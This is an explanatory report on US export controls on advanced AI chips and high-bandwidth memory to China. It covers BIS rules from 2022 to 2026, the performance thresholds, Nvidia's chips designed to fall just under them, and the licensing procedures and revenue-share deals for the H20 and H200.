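# Export controls on AI chips and chip-design software to China, and how they are enforced

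## Export law and the chip supply chain

Since 7 October 2022, the United States has forbidden anyone to sell its most advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has changed the ban many times, mostly to widen it. Since late 2023 the ban has also covered sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is in China, Hong Kong, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened one part of the ban. BIS now considers applications to sell chips of about the class of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal. Its newest rule,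 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre abroad that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US company and the seller reports the sale. Narrower controls apply to some chip-design software.

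### One chip, from design to user

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells processors for training large models but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out each chip's circuits, which contain tens of billions of transistors, and to check them before manufacture. Most of that software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. The US government has its strongest control over the supply chain at this design step because the chip designer and the software companies are largely in the United States.

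The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. According to the market-research firm TrendForce, the ten largest foundries took in almost $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (*Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026), and TSMC's share in the previous quarter was 72%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*, which defines the market slightly differently, puts TSMC's share at 73%, with Samsung of South Korea second and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third. These figures cover all chips, old and new, so they understate how much the AI industry depends on TSMC.

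TSMC is a foreign company, but US law reaches it indirectly through the foreign direct product rule, which puts some foreign-made goods under US control because they were made with US technology. TSMC's factories run on American software and on machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. There is a gap in this control at lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, because the most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. To restrict those machines, the US has depended a good deal on persuading the Dutch government to impose its own controls.

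An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory chips, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS has controlled HBM as a separate item since December 2024. The processor and memory then go into one package. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) that mounts them side by side on a shared layer of silicon.

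Packaging and memory are two of the tightest points in the chip supply chain. Li's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed both as bottlenecks in July, along with foundry output and servers. Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reported that Nvidia and its competitors were still short of chips that month because TSMC had too little advanced capacity, and that the excess demand was going to other foundries and to assembly and testing firms. The US has few companies to supervise under the controls because the chain has so few suppliers, but this shift in demand adds to their number.

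Server makers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States, then fit the packaged chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine. They sell the servers to data-centre operators directly or through distributors. The largest operators, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are American, but many smaller ones are not. The US government has less control at this stage because a server is an ordinary commercial good that a buyer can resell, move or give to somebody else. An American item stays under US rules however many times it changes hands, as BIS explains in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), but US officials may not learn of every resale.

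The chain ends with the user, who may be in a different country from the chip. For example, a company in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on servers in Malaysia. The controls mostly did not cover such rental until November 2026, because BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that the new rule closes.

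### The statute, the regulations and the codes

US export law rests on several statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes both the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is the one that matters for AI chips. The President signed the 2018 Act on 13 August of that year as part of the annual defence bill, and BIS cites it as the basis of its main powers.

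The Act's opening statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code, allows the government to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy and "only to the extent necessary" to further foreign policy, meet international obligations or restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. One listed purpose is to preserve "the qualitative military superiority of the United States", a phrase on which supporters of the chip controls can rely heavily. Opponents can cite the statements that unilateral controls on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective, and that the government must keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership. The Act also directs the President to control the movement of items under US jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by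 foreign persons". A Taiwanese foundry or a Singaporean distributor can therefore break US law while operating entirely outside the United States.

BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, which covers most consumer goods. Sellers classify their own products. They may ask BIS for a ruling, but a seller that chooses the wrong code on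 its own is still liable for exporting without a required licence.

For most items, the seller then looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, where an X means the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, BIS has instead written the destinations into the text of the regulations. The main ones are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. China is in this group, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately in the chip rules and treats it the same way. Licence requirements also apply to groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS maintains for national-security and missile concerns, and now to the five countries of the November 2026 rule.

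A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets some transactions go ahead without a licence application if they meet its conditions.

US export controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an item is exported whenever it leaves the United States, whether somebody ships, carries or transmits it. Goods that only pass through a third country count as an export to their final destination. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also an export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, an in-country transfer takes place when an item stays inside a single foreign country but gets a new user or a new use. For example, a server in Johor can be transferred without leaving its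 rack when a new company takes it over, or when the same company puts it to a different purpose.

### Four grounds for a licence

In *Steps for Using the EAR*, BIS tells exporters to begin by asking "What is it?", "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?" A fifth question, about financing or freight for weapons projects, matters less here. Any of the first four answers can create the need for a licence, but the first two must be considered together because an item's code matters only in combination with a destination.

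A manufacturer in Texas would need no licence to sell one ordinary office server, with no AI chips in it, to a Dutch-owned hosting company that will use it at its site in Kuala Lumpur to run websites for local shops.

If the server instead holds eight advanced AI chips, its code is 4A090, and items under that code have needed a licence for export to Malaysia since 19 November 2026.

The same AI server would not need a licence if it went to the same company's site in Rotterdam, because the Netherlands is not among the listed countries.

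If the hosting company in Rotterdam is owned by a group with headquarters in Shenzhen, the manufacturer needs a licence again, because the buyer's ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. This is true even though the shipment, the address and the work are unchanged. If the buyer were on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that BIS regards as a risk, even the ordinary office server would in most cases need a licence.

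In the last case, the company is Dutch-owned again, but the use is different. The server will join several hundred like it in a hall whose computing power the company rents to a Chinese AI developer. If the manufacturer knows this, it needs a licence, even though the item, destination and buyer would not have required one. If the Dutch company signs the Chinese customer only a year after delivery, the Dutch company needs the licence instead, because the change of use is itself an in-country transfer.

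Licence exceptions mostly help with requirements that arise from the item and its destination, and are generally not available when the requirement arises from who the user is or how the item will be used.

### The declared purpose and China's objection

BIS says the November 2026 rule aims to stop some actors abroad from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against U.S. security and foreign policy. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules use AI, after an executive order changed the term. BIS is concerned about military and intelligence uses: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds a commercial aim, "promoting the global adoption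 of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

The controls apply to civilian as well as military AI. BIS writes that the new restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips, and the need for a licence does not depend on whether a company has military customers. The only exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users. Morrison Foerster describes the policy since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power for frontier AI, for both civilian and military ends. That seems a more accurate account of the rules than one that lists only military dangers. The government would presumably reply that a model capable enough to worry about is useful to an army whoever trained it.

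China objects to both the motive and the reach of the new rule. On 17 November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Guo said that the United States had overstretched national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification. The same day, the Commerce Ministry objected to US interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said the rule departed from what the two heads of state had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times.

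"Long-arm" is a fair description of the law. The 2018 Act explicitly covers foreign persons, and the new rule can require a Malaysian data-centre operator to ask the US government for permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer. The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether security justifies this reach.

### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
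- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes new chip thresholds and extends the controls to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 5 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for AI chips worldwide.
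- 16 January 2025: BIS publishes the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
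- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

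## Which chips are controlled: performance thresholds

Two numbers mainly determine whether a chip falls under 3A090, and so under the licence rules for AI chips. A seller can calculate both from the chip's data sheet and dimensions. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the chip's speed, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. BIS has used both since October 2023, when it replaced an earlier test that Nvidia had designed around within weeks.

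### How to calculate TPP and performance density

AI models spend most of their computing time on one operation, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. In the text of 3A090 that it reissued in February 2025, BIS defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these multiply-and-add operations that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A seller can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

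Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying the speed by the bit length gives roughly the same result whichever bit length the seller uses. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Many chips also have a faster mode for sparse matrices, which contain zeros that the chip can skip. BIS does not count this mode toward TPP. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its brochure also gives a figure with sparsity, but using that figure would double the TPP.

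To calculate performance density, the seller divides TPP by the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). Only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading chips, count towards the area. The area excludes memory but includes circuits that the maker has switched off, and including them later mattered a lot for the H20.

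### The cut-offs in 3A090

The entry has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. A chip needs to match only one row to be covered.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

In practice, a data-centre chip made from one die can avoid the controls only if its TPP is below about 2,400. At 2,400, a chip falls outside the controls only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 850. Just under 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, so the chip needs only about 750 square millimetres, which is feasible.

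The entry covers graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, programmable chips and custom AI chips. It excludes chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, as long as their TPP is under 4,800. When BIS added this exclusion in October 2023, it said it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time. BIS also refused a request to exempt computers that contain only one controlled chip. These computers fall under 4A090, but specialised appliances such as DNA sequencers do not count as computers for this purpose.

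BIS has not changed the thresholds since then. An April 2026 amendment published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, changed only dates in a note to the entry. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes no new chip threshold.

### The sums for six Nvidia chips

The figures below are for the standard data-centre versions and come from Nvidia's published specifications. The one exception is the die area of the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, which is an estimate for its two dies combined. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read its memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with other processors.

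| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 400 | free | covered |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 | covered | covered |
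| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | free | free |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 | covered | covered |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 | covered | covered |

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeds the upper-tier limits of 4,800 and 5.92 by about 4% and 2%. BIS probably chose both numbers with the A100 in mind.

### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 revision

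The first test, which BIS published in October 2022, covered a chip if its link speed was at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing speed was at least 4,800 on a measure close to today's TPP. Counting link speed made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave them idle.

The rule's weakness was that a chip had to meet both the processing-speed and link-speed thresholds to be controlled, so a chip below either one was exempt, however far it exceeded the other. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing speed unchanged, and sold it to China as the A800. It made the H800 in much the same way from the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second. The H800's processing speed was more than three times the rule's threshold.

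A buyer could partly offset the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned of other chips that could train AI models nearly as well as those it had restricted.

The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own for a chip to be controlled. This covered both the A800 and H800. (In the same document BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the link-speed criterion, but the new text of 3A090 contains none.) BIS also added a performance density criterion to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.0, so all three would be controlled. Splitting it into four would avoid the controls, because each chip would have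 a TPP of 1,248 and the rules set no density limit below a TPP of 1,600, but the designer would then have to connect four weaker chips to do the work of one.

### The H20

Nvidia responded to the new limits with the H20, which uses the same large die as the H100 but has most of the computing circuits switched off. This lowers its TPP to 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 cut-off. The whole die still counts as area, so the density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for chips of this speed. Putting the same working circuits on a die half the size would have been cheaper, but the density would have been 5.8 and the chip would have needed a licence.

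The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing speed. But the 2023 test did not measure memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and links at the full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's limit.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is producing text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, reading them once takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. Because reading the weights takes up nearly all the time on both chips, the H20 produces each token faster despite its slower arithmetic.

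This advantage shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because reading the weights once produces a token for each of them. On these simplified figures, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 40 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster beyond that point. Long conversations make memory bandwidth matter more again, because the chip must also read stored data for each user.

In training, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The H20 would need at least six times as long as the H100 for the same work. But the distinction between training and use has become less clear, because in reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model writes many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is the kind of work that suits an H20.

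BIS did eventually require a licence for the H20, by a letter to Nvidia that left the published cut-offs as they were.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

HBM sold on its own comes under a third part of the entry, 3A090.c. It needs a licence for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries if its bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. The figure for the graphics memory in a gaming card is typically below 1. The limit therefore falls in a wide gap between the two kinds of memory, and a manufacturer would have trouble building a useful product just under it.

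The control defines high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by its performance, so a maker cannot avoid it by departing from the industry's HBM standard. It excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS then judges the whole package as a processor, by TPP and performance density. The H20's fast memory therefore did not bring it under the memory control.

In the rule that created the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), BIS cited the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need as the reason for it. The control also affects AI chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, which the processor limits mostly cannot reach. Those chips need HBM too, and none of its three main makers is Chinese.

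A narrow licence exception lets sellers ship memory to packaging sites. The seller must know who designed the finished chip, may not sell through distributors and must ship straight to the packaging site. Some sites must send the finished packages back to the seller, who counts the memory units in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping more. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days. The finished chip must also normally stay below the limits in 3A090.

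China's leading memory maker is producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it.

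### Can a threshold avoid products built just below it?

When a performance threshold is public, companies that want Chinese sales will probably design the best chip it allows. Nvidia did this with gaming cards. Its RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold for gaming cards, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D's performance density is well over 5.92, but density doesn't matter for a gaming card with a TPP under 4,800.

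A chip designed to fall just below the threshold isn't always a sign that the control has failed. If the threshold measures what the government is worried about, the government has decided to tolerate chips just below it. Problems come from the qualities it doesn't measure. To pass the 2022 test, Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and kept all of its arithmetic performance. To pass the 2023 test, it had to cut the H100's arithmetic performance by 85% and still pay for the full die. On that comparison, the 2023 test was much better, at least for restricting training, and its main omission was memory bandwidth.

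Under the rule BIS issued in January 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS appears to have set these limits to fit an existing product. The B200 exceeds both limits.

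The January rule also makes it much harder to design chips to fall just within the threshold. Its summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the total computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its US customers have received. A chip made only for China has no US customers, so its export limit would be zero. Tying exports to domestic sales may come closest to a threshold that nobody can profitably design for, although it works only where each sale already needs a licence.

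### Joining many weaker chips

TPP and density describe a single chip, but large models are trained on thousands. It takes about 6,700 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of 1,000 H100s. At Nvidia's rated power, the H20s would draw about 2.7 megawatts and the H100s 0.7. The buyer also needs more servers, cabling and engineering, and some of the added computing capacity goes unused while the chips exchange data.

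A limit per chip therefore does more to raise the cost of computing power than to limit how much a buyer can get. A rich company with cheap electricity and a steady supply of permitted chips can afford much of the extra cost. The performance-density rule raises the cost further because sellers must use more silicon to reach the same speed.

BIS could instead count total computing power. The older control on computers, in another entry of the Commerce Control List, is already based on the combined performance of many chips, as BIS pointed out to a commenter in 2023. The November 2026 rule also limits rented computing power this way, to 12,000,000 TPP per data centre or group of linked data centres. A limit on the total is harder to enforce than a limit on each chip, because a seller can check a chip's specification before shipping but can't work out the total without knowing what other equipment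 the buyer has.

### Should the line stay, rise or follow China?

The argument for a fixed threshold is that the gap between the best chips and those allowed under the threshold should widen. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying only a couple of generations ahead, which he called a sliding scale, no longer suited the strategic environment and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". A fixed threshold widens the gap as chips improve, without BIS having to revise the rule. When BIS set the threshold at 4,800, the best Nvidia chip on the market had a TPP about three times that high. The B200's TPP is seven and a half times the threshold. A fixed threshold also makes it easier for companies to plan.

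Because ordinary products also improve, a fixed performance limit eventually covers goods that sell in the millions, which no agency can track. American firms then lose sales without much gain in security. The exclusion for non-data-centre chips only postpones this problem, since gaming cards have already passed the 4,800 threshold.

Older computer controls dealt with this by changing the threshold. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure of computer speed and set new control levels, following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. By the time of the 2023 chip rule, the computer threshold on that measure was 29 and about to rise to 70. Even 3A090 has one threshold that changes over time, in a note for foundries. In some cases, they must presume that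 a chip is controlled unless it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that figure rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A rising threshold limits the controls to a manageable number of products. It also lets Chinese buyers get better chips every few years on a predictable schedule, and if computing power limits Chinese AI developers, their models would improve too. In January 2026, BIS raised the performance ceiling for possible sales more than fourfold, from 4,800 to 21,000, but set no timetable for raising it again.

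The third option is to base the threshold on what China can make for itself. The argument is that blocking sales of chips China can already make mostly shifts those sales to Chinese companies, while selling it chips well beyond its own ability gives buyers something they could not otherwise have. BIS has some sympathy for this approach. In 2023 it told commenters that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not manufacture, and that it would monitor Chinese production and adjust the controls as warranted. The 2018 Act's warning about unilateral controls also supports this approach.

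A threshold based on what China can make requires a test for when China can make something. Chinese HBM would pass if a few working samples were enough, but not if the test were supply in volume. Volume seems the better standard, because AI developers need chips by the tens of thousands and a small domestic output would leave most of that demand unmet. But volume is much harder for BIS to measure than a chip's speed, and Chinese companies have reasons to overstate their output when they want controls lifted and to understate it when they fear new ones. BIS would therefore need regular estimates of Chinese production, which could be disputed, whereas it can apply the current threshold by calculating from a chip's specifications.

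## How licences for China are granted, refused and priced

A chip above the thresholds can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. Since 2025 the US government has changed the licence terms far more than the thresholds, and it has begun to charge for licences.

### From application to decision

The seller files an application that lists the item, quantity, value, parties to the sale and intended use. BIS then has nine days to act on it or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or refusal. If a department doesn't reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

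If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a Commerce Department official. The chair hears the other departments' views but may decide against the majority. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for all of this, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant.

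This procedure gives the Commerce Department considerable power over cases that nobody appeals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for the H200. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. The chair may overrule objections, so doing so isn't improper in itself, but it would be more serious if the objecting departments had no real chance to appeal.

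BIS also publishes a review policy for each kind of item. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. The regulations don't define what would be enough, so many sellers never apply. For that reason, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when it dropped the presumption for H200-class chips. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer, quantity and use with no presumption either way, and they can still refuse.

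Before refusing a licence, BIS sends the applicant its reasons and allows 20 days for a reply. The applicant can appeal a refusal to the under secretary, who also runs BIS. A licence normally lasts four years. BIS may attach conditions, such as a maximum quantity, a ban on resale, limits on who may use the chips, or a requirement to report each delivery. It can also revise, suspend or revoke the licence without notice.

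### The "is informed" letter

BIS can also impose licence requirements on individual companies. Several parts of the EAR require a seller to get a licence once BIS has informed it that a sale carries an unacceptable risk of the item being used in, or diverted to, a particular end use, such as a Chinese supercomputer. This notice is called an "is informed" letter. BIS can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

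A letter takes effect when the company receives it. A published rule can take effect nearly as quickly once BIS has written it, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment first. The January 2026 rule on the H200, for example, took effect on the day it was published. A letter therefore saves BIS time mostly in drafting, because BIS can name a product and a destination without devising a threshold that works for the whole industry.

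BIS does not publish the letters it sends to companies. The public learned of the 2022 letter on Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the 2025 letter on the H20, because Nvidia is a listed company and had to warn its shareholders. An unlisted company might never have mentioned them. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one may go on selling a similar product.

Letters and rules are both hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets American courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. Other companies, Congress and foreign governments can at least read a published rule and object to it. The company that receives a letter is often the only outsider who has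 read it, and it may be reluctant to object because it will need more licences from BIS.

### The H20: stopped by letter, released for a share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. A few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, so it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

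The administration reversed course about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, and said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

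The US government had stopped H20 sales with one letter, but it needed China's cooperation to restart them, and by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials pressed Chinese companies to buy elsewhere. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter, out of total revenue of $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). A 15% share of those sales would be about $7.5 million.

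### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing speed but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In BIS's press release, Kessler argued that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them and give less business to Huawei.

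BIS turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. The chips must meet limits on speed and memory bandwidth, and the applicant must certify a long list of facts. Without that certification, BIS goes back to presuming that it will refuse the licence.

Some of the conditions protect American customers. A sale may not delay any US order for the seller's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for US users. The foundry condition could be much stricter than the rule's cap, which limits exports to half of US shipments. Nvidia was short of capacity at TSMC in July 2026, and TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so a literal reading of the condition would have ruled out most new production for China. BIS seems to have read it more loosely, or to have accepted that the chips came from existing stock.

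Other conditions concern the buyer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is involved. It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. It must also verify that nobody will pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

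An independent laboratory must also check every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

A seller can't avoid these checks by shipping straight from the factory in Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for reexports, exports from abroad and transfers within China. BIS also presumes refusal for sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

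In return, the seller takes on a new legal risk that the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* calls "certification risk". A false statement to BIS is a violation, and although Nvidia can measure a chip's bandwidth itself, it has to rely largely on its customer for the list of people who will log in to a data centre in China.

### Many approvals, few deliveries

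BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Some of the rest may have been waiting for a decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the approval figure on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) calls this an unusual disclosure of licensing data.

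The committee's figures include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, so two parts of the US government judged the same buyers differently. The applicants did not necessarily break the rule, because the EAR defines military end users separately and the Pentagon's list does not by itself trigger a licence requirement.

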